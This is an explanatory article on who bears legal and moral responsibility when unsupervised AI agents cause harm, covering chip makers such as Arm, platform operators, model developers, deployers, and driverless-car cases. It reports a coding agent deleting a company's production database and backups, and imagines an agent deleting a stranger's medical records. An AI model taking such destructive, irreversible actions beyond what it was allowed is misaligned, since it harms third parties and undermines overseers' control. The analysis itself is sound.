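# Who is responsible for the hardware that runs AI without human supervision

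## The companies between a chip and a harm, and what responsibility means

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, without a person approving each one. Chip designers now sell processors meant for agents that run day and night. If an agent does damage, the person harmed could in principle blame the company that designed the chip, the company whose data centre it ran in, the company that trained the model, or whoever put the agent to work. Courts and legislatures have only begun to decide which of them is liable for what.

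A four-person bookkeeping firm takes over a retired web designer's cloud storage account. One Friday evening, somebody at the firm tells an AI agent to free up space by removing files that nobody needs, then goes home. The account still holds the appointment and treatment records of a physiotherapist, who is an old customer of the designer and has never heard of the bookkeepers. At about three in the morning, the agent finds that nobody at the firm has ever opened her files and deletes them, along with the backups, which are in the same storage.

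Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours and also hurt PocketOS's customers, who had no part in running the agent. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, cites a similar case in a brief and found no case law on whether the model provider, the company deploying the agent or the end user is legally responsible, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

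### The chain of supply

The bookkeepers' AI agent depends on five companies. One, the chip designer, designs the processors, and a factory, often a separate firm, makes them. A server maker builds them into machines with memory, power and network connections. A platform operator buys the machines and rents out computing and storage, and a model developer trains the AI model that the agent runs on. The bookkeepers are the deployer, the business that puts the system to use.

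Two kinds of chip were involved that night, and both worked as their designers intended. Accelerators, usually GPUs, did most of the model's arithmetic. A host processor, or CPU, scheduled the accelerators' work and ran the agent's software tools, so the delete command passed through it.

| Company | What it knows about the use | What it can change before the sale | What it can still stop afterwards |
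|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The kind of work the chip suits, and its large direct customers | The design, the security features, the choice of buyers | Software updates and future shipments; as a rule, not a job already running |
| Factory | The design, and who ordered it | Manufacturing quality; whether to take the order | Later batches |
| Server maker | The buyer, and the configuration it ordered | Assembly, built-in control software, the choice of buyers | Updates, repairs and later orders |
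| Platform operator | Who pays, how much computing they use and when; seldom what for | Access rules, a confirmation step before deletion, where backups sit | The running job; it can also restore files if another copy exists |
| Model developer | The model's abilities and known failures; also the agent's requests, if the model runs on its own service | Training, testing, default settings | Access to the model, if it runs on the developer's service; very little if the customer holds a copy |
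| Deployer | The task, the data, the access it gave the agent | Before the run: the instruction, the permissions, the approval setting | The agent itself, at any moment, provided somebody is awake |

The three hardware companies lose nearly all control over the machine once it ships. The platform operator is the first company down the chain from the chip that can shut it down at any hour, but it has no particular reason to, because a customer deleting files from its own account looks like ordinary activity.

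Among the software companies, the problem is that knowledge of the risks is divided. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' limits but not how customers will use them, while users understand their own use but may never hear of failures the developer has seen. The developer may keep what it knows confidential, or may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also come only from a combination of faults that would each do little harm alone, such as an agent that deletes data too readily and backups kept beside the originals.

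They propose that regulators leave the main responsibility with the user and give each supplier a share, according to its contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Microsoft, a large platform operator, helped pay for the research, though the proposal would add to suppliers' duties.

Real supply chains are more complicated than the table's six rows. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents and finds relationships among about 9,700 organisations, which it describes as a network rather than a line. One company often holds several roles. For example, a cloud provider may also train models and sell applications. Such a company has the knowledge of two or three rows combined, so it has a weaker excuse when it pleads ignorance. Public documents omit private deals, so the physiotherapist may struggle even to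 find out whose model and whose machines the agent used.

### What "without human supervision" means

"Without human supervision" covers a range of arrangements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five, each named for the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and direction while the agent plans and acts. An approver is consulted only when the agent gets stuck or reaches a step that needs approval. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

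If the bookkeepers had approved every deletion, one of them might have noticed a stranger's name on a folder. If they had asked to approve only consequential steps, the outcome would have depended on whether the software classified deleting an unopened folder as consequential. But they were only observers, and they couldn't use the off switch because they were asleep.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, illustrates this. In March 2026 it asked by default before every file write and command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From August 14, new sessions on several subscription plans began in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the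 default in Claude Code* (2026). A user can switch modes with a keystroke, and an administrator can fix one for a whole organisation. The vendor, the administrator and the user therefore all help determine how much autonomy the agent has. The chip plays no part in that decision, since even a processor sold for agents, such as Arm's AGI CPU, executes a delete command the same way whether or not a person approved it.

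Step-by-step approval does not prove real supervision, though. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Still, after approving about two hundred prompts, a tired bookkeeper could easily have approved the loss of the physiotherapist's records.

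### Four meanings of responsibility

Calling a company "responsible" for the deletion could mean that the company caused the loss, deserves blame for it, owes the physiotherapist money, or has a duty to prevent similar losses in the future. Arguments about chip makers often shift from one of these meanings to another.

Causing the loss is the weakest of the four. All six companies caused it in the limited sense that it would not have happened without them, but that is also true of the electricity supplier. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of "many hands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths.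 Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the two researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any single person.

Blame requires more than a causal link. Most accounts also require that the person could have known what might follow and was free to act otherwise. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, defines blame as causation plus fault. This test clears the factory but not the bookkeepers, who didn't check what was in the account before handing it to the agent. Whether the model developer is to blame depends on whether it had seen its agent delete too freely before.

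Responsibility is harder to judge for the chip designer than for the factory. The designer knows that some customers will leave agents unattended and that some of those agents will go wrong. But a car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, and hardly anyone thinks that this alone puts it at fault. The case for holding the designer responsible would be stronger if it knew of a particular buyer and a particular danger.

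Someone who did nothing wrong can still have to pay compensation. Cooper and colleagues note that societies sometimes hold a party accountable because it can afford to pay or because of its position in an organisation. If a junior employee carelessly typed the instruction, the firm may have to pay, and its insurer may end up covering the bill. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary in *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view is that English law would not treat the agent itself as a careless employee, because an AI tool is not a person. The taskforce is an expert group that publishes non-binding statements of English law on new technology.

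Contracts also shift liability between companies. A model developer may exclude liability for a customer's particular use and make the deployer responsible for testing, as the law firm Clyde & Co explains in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). Such a clause only settles which of the companies that signed it pays. The physiotherapist has no contract with them, so she has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, which applies between people who have no contract.

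The duty to prevent the next harm belongs to whoever can do something useful about it. After the PocketOS deletion, the founder, Jer Crane, considered the surrounding systems a bigger problem than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface had let one call wipe a storage volume and its backups without confirmation. The same reasoning applies to the bookkeepers' platform operator, which could protect all its customers by adding a confirmation step and moving the backups, even if a court decided that it owed the physiotherapist nothing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose distinctions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to computing, called duties that come with a position "role-responsibility".

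The four meanings can therefore point to four different companies. The chip designer is among the causes, the bookkeepers deserve most of the blame, their insurer pays, and the platform operator ought to change its product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, warns of a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly redirect blame to the others. A company can easily do this by answering a question about prevention with a denial of blame.

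### The basic terms of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The physiotherapist would have to show that the bookkeepers owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused her loss. Letting an agent run overnight on an unexamined account looks careless. Against the platform operator, she might point to the backups, since courts generally treat departing from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. In England, a developer or deployer can be liable for what an AI system does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, this depends on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy, and the supervision that someone exercised or should have exercised, so the approval setting is relevant to liability.

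In the United States, she could prove carelessness and still lose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) defines the general duty of care there in terms of foreseeable physical injury, and lost records are mostly an economic injury. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should widen the duty to cover economic harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

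Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took reasonable care, so the model developer might have to pay even if its testing had been faultless. It applies only to limited classes of case, including abnormally dangerous activities and defective products. In England, strict product liability covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. The Taskforce thinks it probably matters for AI only where the AI is part of a physical product, which would leave the physiotherapist out. The American version is closer to negligence. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that since 1998 influential guidance has had US judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness.

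Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several liable parties, who then settle the shares among themselves. Suppose a court puts the physiotherapist's loss at $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the bookkeepers, 30% to the platform operator and 10% to the model developer. If the bookkeepers are bankrupt, she can still collect the full sum from the platform operator, which may recover $10,000 from the developer and bear the other $90,000 itself. If each party were liable only for its own share, she would get $40,000. A small share of the fault can therefore be very expensive for a rich supplier when the deployer cannot pay.

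A product is defective if its design, manufacture or accompanying information makes it unsafe in a foreseeable use, whereas misuse means that somebody caused harm with a sound product. If the bookkeepers had told the agent to ask before deleting anything and it deleted the records anyway, that would point to a defect. If they had told it to wipe every file older than a year, the agent would have worked properly and the fault would lie in the instruction. If an intruder had broken into the account and used the agent to delete the records, the Taskforce thinks it unlikely that the developer or deployer would be liable, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse.

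It is hard to call leaving the agent alone all night misuse when vendors advertise that use. Anthropic presents its automated mode as a way to leave a model running for hours. The chips were neither defective nor misused in any of these versions. Under the American component-parts rule, the maker of a sound part is not liable for a defective product unless it was substantially involved in integrating the part into that product. The physiotherapist would have a simpler case against the chip designer or the factory if a faulty processor had garbled a file name and sent the delete command to the wrong folder.

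## Arm's AGI CPU, a processor sold for AI agents

On March 24, 2026, Arm, a British company that had spent 35 years designing processors for other firms to build, announced the AGI CPU, the first chip it would sell itself. It is a host processor for data centres. AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, but the chip is an ordinary processor with no AI model inside it. Arm (2026) lists up to 136 cores, the units that carry out instructions, and a power rating of 300 watts. Meta helped develop the chip and is the lead partner. Other customers include OpenAI, Cloudflare and SAP. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the chip.

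The release presents the chip as a response to "continuously running agents that reason, plan and act". Mohamed Awad, who heads Arm's cloud AI business, wrote in *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, "Historically, the human was the bottleneck in computing". He meant that computers could work only as fast as people could interact with them, and that agents remove this limit. Awad was writing about speed and wasn't advising anyone to stop checking what agents do, but the machine also has to wait when a person approves each step.

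Few of the chips are in use as of December 2026. Server makers had early systems available at the launch, according to the release, and in October Arm (2026) presented the chip in partners' rack systems. Arm expects the first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027. On the November earnings call, management said any earlier shipments would not be significant, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*. The date doesn't seem to have slipped. *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (Wang, 2026) had reported that shipments would come by the end of 2026, but Arm was already pointing to early 2027 in May, according to MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

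An agent that deleted the physiotherapist's records tonight would therefore almost certainly be using another host processor. Nvidia sells one named Vera, which uses Arm technology, as do the processors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds. Intel sells the Xeon 6, which Nvidia uses in some of its AI servers, and AMD sells the EPYC line.

### What a host processor does while an agent works

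The bookkeepers' agent would use the host processor roughly as follows:

1. The instruction to free up space arrives as text. The host processor combines it with the agent's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, converts everything to numbers and holds it in memory.
2. It finds a free accelerator and passes the numbers over. The accelerator runs the model and returns the output, which might be a request to list the files in a folder.
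3. The agent's software, running on the host processor, compares the request with the permission settings. If they require approval, the software waits for a person. Otherwise it runs the tool.
4. The host processor fetches the file list from storage, adds it to the record of the task so far and sends the longer record back to the accelerator.
5. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model reports that the task is finished.

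The same chip does this for many agents at once, working on one while another waits for storage. *The agentic inflection point* (Bhattacharjee, 2026), a post on Arm's developer site, divides the work into orchestration, such as scheduling agents and managing memory, and execution support, such as handling tool calls.

Any supervision happens in software at the third step, so a business could run a closely supervised agent on an AGI CPU or an unsupervised one on a ten-year-old server.

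The chip adds speed and lowers costs. Arm estimates that a rack of its chips does more than twice the work of a rack of x86 chips, the family that Intel and AMD make, and saves up to $10 billion in equipment per gigawatt of data centre. The testing firm Signal65 also measured about twice the performance per rack, but against an AMD chip older than AMD's newest generation. How much an agent gains depends on the task. Bhattacharjee cites Georgia Tech researchers who attributed 90.6% of an agent's delay to work on the CPU. That was the highest figure among the workloads they profiled, and a task that consists mostly of model reasoning would gain far less.

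Faster machines could make supervision less attractive. Suppose a job has 200 steps, and each takes the machines three seconds to run and a person ten seconds to approve. The job takes about 43 minutes, and the machines are idle for 33 of them. Doubling the machines' speed saves five minutes, while removing the approver saves 33. The faster chip raises the person's share of the total time from 77% to 87%, which slightly increases an already strong incentive to remove the approver.

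### From licensing designs to selling chips

In Arm's older business, a company such as Amazon licenses a design, builds its own chip around it and pays Arm a royalty on each chip. With the AGI CPU, Arm designs the whole chip, pays for the manufacturing and sells it under its own name.

Arm's decision to sell chips matters in law because product liability falls mainly on businesses that sell or distribute products. A company that only licenses a design usually escapes it, although American courts have made exceptions for licensors that played a large part in designing or making a product that carries their brand. In the United States, a seller also implicitly promises the buyer that its goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, unless the contract excludes this. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to March 2026 warns investors that selling chips brings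 risks that "differ materially" from those of licensing, including manufacturing defects. It also lists product liability among the claims the company may face, but the list includes labour disputes and privacy too, so it isn't much evidence of a specific worry.

The change would matter to the physiotherapist only if a faulty chip had caused the deletion. Arm would then be an obvious company to sue. If Arm had only licensed the design, she would look first to the company that sold the chip.

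The practical changes may matter more than the legal ones. A seller has a record of its buyers, can refuse orders and can update the chip's built-in software. Arm also plans to publish a reference design for a complete server, with supporting software. That would involve it more in the design of other companies' machines than selling only the chip would, which could count against it under the component-parts rule.

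### Foresight, advertising and profit

Arm built its launch around agents that run continuously, so it can hardly claim that unattended agents surprised it. But it knew of the risk only in general, and didn't know about the bookkeepers or any other specific danger.

General knowledge of this kind can still create a duty. A ladder maker knows that some customers will fall, though not which ones, and ought to fit non-slip feet because they are cheap and they work. Processor designers have an equivalent to some extent. Hardware can keep one agent's memory separate from another's, so that a fault or break-in in one job doesn't expose another customer's data, and it can help protect activity logs from tampering. However, no processor can distinguish a folder that nobody needs from a physiotherapist's records. Arm's foresight is therefore a reason to expect good isolation and secure logs from it,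 but not to blame it for an agent's poor judgement about files.

Advertising a use goes further than foreseeing it, because the company cannot later call that use misuse. The trade site SiliconANGLE (2026) described the AGI CPU as designed for AI that performs business tasks autonomously, which is a fair reading of Arm's own material. Arm's advertising is aimed at people who buy server racks. The bookkeepers have probably never heard of the chip, and they left their agent alone because the product they were using allowed it. The company that sold them the agent had far more influence over that choice than Arm did. Arm did not claim in its launch material that the chip makes unattended agents safe. It would be more responsible if it had, since a buyer might then have dropped a safeguard in reliance on the claim.

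Arm hopes for up to $2 billion in AGI CPU revenue over its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, and MarketBeat reports a target of $15 billion for fiscal 2031. The forecasts depend on agents becoming common, which Arm expects will lead data centres to need more than four times their current CPU capacity per gigawatt. Arm therefore has little commercial reason to publicise the case for supervising agents closely.

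Profit alone doesn't put anyone at fault. A better argument is that those who gain from a risky activity should help pay for its losses, even if they did nothing wrong. This could justify an insurance pool funded by everyone who earns money from agents, including Arm, TSMC, the cloud companies and the model developers. Arm's share might be fairly small, since it expects a gross margin of only 30% to 40% on the first version of the chip.

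### A general-purpose part

Arm could answer that it sells a general-purpose part. The hardware fits that description, since many cores and fast memory help a database as much as they help an agent, and the launch customers also plan to use the chip for networking and for hosting ordinary business applications. But in Arm's marketing, Bhattacharjee calls the chip "purpose-built" for coordinating agents, which is good evidence of what Arm expects customers to do with it. The general-purpose defence helps Arm against a charge that it supplied a tool for causing harm, since nearly everything agents do is lawful and much of it is useful, but it doesn't help Arm deny that it foresaw unattended use.

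Arm's better defence is that other companies choose the safeguards. The platform operator, the model developer and the deployer each know more than Arm about the job and can prevent the loss more cheaply. The defence is weaker for Meta, which helped develop the chip. Meta also runs data centres, trains models and offers AI products to the public, so it can't argue that another company further down the supply chain chose the safeguards.

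Neither Arm's launch release nor Awad's announcement mentions safety duties, whether Arm's own or its customers'. The annual report's account of principal risks covers manufacturing defects, export restrictions and cyberattacks on Arm, but not harm that customers' agents might do to other people. Leaving out safety duties is normal for a processor launch, but a chipmaker can address agent safety, as Nvidia does by selling safety software for agents alongside its chips.

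### "Someone else would sell it"

If Arm withdrew the AGI CPU, data centres would presumably buy Vera, Xeon or EPYC chips instead and run the same agents on them. Rivals might struggle to fill the gap in the short term. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said in May that supply became a problem beyond the first $1 billion of orders, according to Quartz (2026). But TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, so some of the capacity Arm gave up would probably go to them. Over a few years, the factual claim that other companies would replace Arm's supply looks right for the AGI CPU.

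The argument that rivals would "sell it anyway" looks much weaker for Arm's business as a whole, because many of those rivals would be selling Arm's technology. Arm-based chips had more than half of the server market at the largest cloud companies in 2025, according to AlphaSense's summary.

Philosophers have debated the morality of this excuse for decades. Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George objects to the work, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post. Williams thought George's own part in the work mattered, and that comparing outcomes missed this. Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), had more sympathy for the excuse. He found it hard to see what a refusal achieves if it changes nothing for the victims,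 even through the example it sets.

Glover did not extend this sympathy to people who each do a small part of a larger harm. In his example, a hundred bandits each take a single bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager could notice any one bandit's theft, but all of them lose their lunch. Derek Parfit drew a general principle from such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Without a principle like this, three companies that knowingly supplied the same poisoner could each be excused because the other two supplied him as well.

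These examples all start from something wrong, such as theft or weapons work, and selling a server processor isn't wrong in that way. Arm would need the excuse only if a particular sale were wrong, for example because Arm knew that the buyer's agents kept breaking into hospital systems. Even then, the existence of Intel wouldn't make the sale right.

Theories of complicity distinguish the two situations. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds people accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in its shared project, even if no single contribution was decisive. Arm and Meta share a project of building data centres, but neither has joined a project of deleting a stranger's medical records. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends among other things on how essential the contribution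 was and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Arm's contribution is less essential because Arm is easy to replace, and there was no harmful purpose for it to share. On either account, its complicity in the physiotherapist's loss is close to nil. It would be considerably greater if Arm kept filling orders from the buyer whose agents attacked hospitals.

The problem of many hands, however, is a warning against excusing everyone. Dennis Thompson, who named the problem in a 1980 article about public officials, did not accept that an official escapes responsibility because a colleague would have done the same. He wanted to judge each person by their own contribution, knowledge and freedom to act. Under his approach, the bookkeepers would be responsible for their own carelessness, but Arm would still be responsible for the isolation features it built or left out and for the customers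 it chose.

Replaceability does matter when the aim is to prevent the next loss. The physiotherapist would be no safer if Arm alone stopped selling host processors, and if Arm alone added an expensive safeguard, some buyers might switch to Intel. That is a reason for a rule that binds every chip designer, so that none can undercut the others by leaving the safeguard out. Even without such a rule, Arm could do more than most designers, because a security feature built into its basic technology could reach Nvidia's, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's processors as well as its own.

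## Driverless cars and the makers of their chips

For about ten years, courts and legislators have dealt with cars in which chips and software do some or all of the driving. The supply chain resembles the one behind the bookkeepers' agent. One company designs the chip, another may write the driving software, a carmaker puts everything together, and the person behind the wheel may or may not be watching the road. Three disputes show who has borne responsibility in practice, and no court held a chip designer liable in any of them.

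### Mobileye and Tesla

The Israeli company Mobileye makes the EyeQ3 chip, which it sold with its own software for recognising vehicles and lanes in camera images. Tesla used the chip in the first version of Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching. In May 2016 a Tesla with this chip was in a fatal crash in Florida, and in late July the two companies ended their partnership, according to Globes' *Mobileye chairman slams Tesla on safety*.

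The car had driven into a lorry crossing its path. Mobileye said afterwards that it had designed its automatic braking to prevent rear-end collisions, and that it would not offer detection of crossing vehicles until 2018. In September its chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" (Fortune, *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together*, 2016). He also disliked Tesla's mixed messages, since it boasted about what Autopilot could do while warning drivers to keep their hands on the wheel (Entrepreneur, *Tesla Was 'Pushing the Envelope in Terms of Safety,' Mobileye Claims*).

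Tesla attributed Mobileye's criticism of Autopilot's safety to commercial motives, saying it began after Mobileye learned that Tesla was developing its own vision system, according to Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016). Mobileye answered in a press release, which Electrek (2016) printed, that Shashua had raised the danger of hands-free driving with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in May 2015, and that Musk had assured him drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla launched Autopilot with hands-free use that autumn. Electrek noted that the release did not answer some of Tesla's most serious allegations, including that Mobileye had used questionable methods to keep Tesla as a customer.

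Both accounts could be true, since a supplier can have a real safety concern and also resent losing the business. But if the May 2015 conversation went as Mobileye describes, Mobileye knew much more than Arm knows about its customers' agents. It knew the buyer, the product and the danger months before the launch and a year before the crash, and it kept supplying the chip.

Ending the partnership with Tesla wasn't simple for Mobileye either. Fortune (2016) reported that after the split was announced, Mobileye promised to keep improving the EyeQ3 in Teslas already on the road, including its crash avoidance and automatic steering. Cutting off those updates would have expressed Mobileye's disapproval but also made the existing cars less safe.

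The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported on the Florida crash in 2017. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for not paying attention because he relied too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let the car's driver disengage from driving for long periods. It did not list Mobileye's chip as a cause.

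### The Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo in which Uber had installed its own experimental driving system, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The sensors worked, and Uber's system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of how she had been moving, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the system to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When the software recognised an emergency,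 with little more than a second left, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to avoid braking at false alarms. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's setup deactivated them whenever its system was driving, according to METRO Magazine.

Uber relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to catch such failures. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit Herzberg.

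The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Visual Expert, a site about human perception and accidents, criticises this ranking for focusing on Vasquez and playing down Uber's failings. The ranking has no direct legal force, since US law keeps the board's reports out of damages suits, but the punishment also fell mainly on Vasquez.

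In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum, and in December 2020 it agreed to sell its driverless-car division to Aurora, a start-up. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, who often had little control over it. Vasquez had more control than most people in that position, because she could have put her phone away, but she was the only person convicted and had the least influence over the design.

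The suppliers all said that their products were not to blame. Nvidia, whose chips ran Uber's software, suspended its own tests on public roads, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that Uber used Nvidia's chips but not its driving software. Velodyne, which made the laser sensor, said that the sensor could detect a pedestrian in the dark and that other parts of the system determined whether the car braked. Aptiv, a supplier of Volvo's standard safety system, pointed out that Uber had disabled it. No prosecutor charged any of the three. The NTSB's account of the crash supports them, because it attributes the failure to how Uber's software handled good data.

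### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

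In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

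The jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. Florida has abolished joint and several liability for most cases of this kind, so Tesla owes only its own third, about $43 million. Under the older rule, it could have had to pay McGee's share too, about $86 million more. Even without that rule, Tesla faces a bill of $243 million in total, although the jury considered it half as much at fault as the driver.

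Tesla's best argument is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and had agreed to stay attentive. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and that its marketing encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury's division of fault suggests that it accepted both arguments.

The case is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found McGee mainly responsible. That argument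 isn't strong by itself, because a company can behave badly and still bear less than half the responsibility for an accident.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least apply Florida's cap on punitive damages of three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). The cap's effect depends on which figure the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut the award by $72 million, but three times the whole loss is $387 million, which would not reduce it.

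The jury assigned fault only to Tesla and McGee. By 2019 Tesla was writing its own driving software, so the plaintiffs had little reason to sue the chipmaker. Their complaint concerned where Autopilot would run, how it kept drivers attentive, and what Tesla had told them about it, and a chip supplier controls none of these.

### The component-parts rule

Suppose the plaintiffs had sued a chip designer anyway. In most American states, the outcome would depend on section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, writes restatements to summarise the law, and they become binding only where courts adopt them. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable for harm that the finished product causes in two situations:

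1. The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this text in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (Drowota, 2001). Komatsu had sold metal presses to a microwave-oven factory. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the machine if anyone reached in. The factory had to turn one curtain off because the layout of the production line put a robot in the beam's path. McArthur Davis reached between the posts of the disabled curtain to clear some scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. As with Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe, the supplier's safety feature was sound, but somebody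 further down the chain had disabled it. A federal trial judge had ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law contained such a rule. The court answered that it did, and that every court presented with the question had reached the same conclusion.

The usual justification is that if suppliers answered for other companies' designs, they would have to hire experts to check machines they had no part in developing, and the company that designed the machine is already responsible for it. This argument is convincing for suppliers of parts like chains or electric motors. It is less convincing when the supplier understands the technology better than its customers do, as a large AI chip company often will.

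The official commentary gives examples of "substantial participation", which the Tennessee court also adopted. A supplier participates substantially if the manufacturer invites it to design a part that will work specifically in that product, or to help change the product so that the part fits, or if it has a large say in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the manufacturer's specifications or giving technical advice about the part isn't enough.

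The closest case to an ordinary chip sale may be *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry* (Carter, 2004), from a Texas appeals court. Toshiba sold an electronic motor-speed controller to an aluminium plant, which wired it so that slow speed depended on a single switch closing properly. When the switch failed, the controller treated the open circuit as a signal for full speed. This had happened ten to twelve times before the machine startled Shannon Henry, who caught his clothing and fell. A jury awarded him and his wife $430,610.

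The appeals court held that Toshiba owed them nothing. The controller had responded correctly to the signal it received, and supplying a 46-page manual with wiring diagrams and a telephone helpline did not amount to participation. Henry's side thought Toshiba should have warned the plant about relying on one switch. The judges held that a supplier must warn of a part's general dangers but need not investigate how each customer uses it. They also accepted that a safety feature needed in one application might be useless or harmful in another, since the same controller could run a fan, a water pump or a rock crusher.

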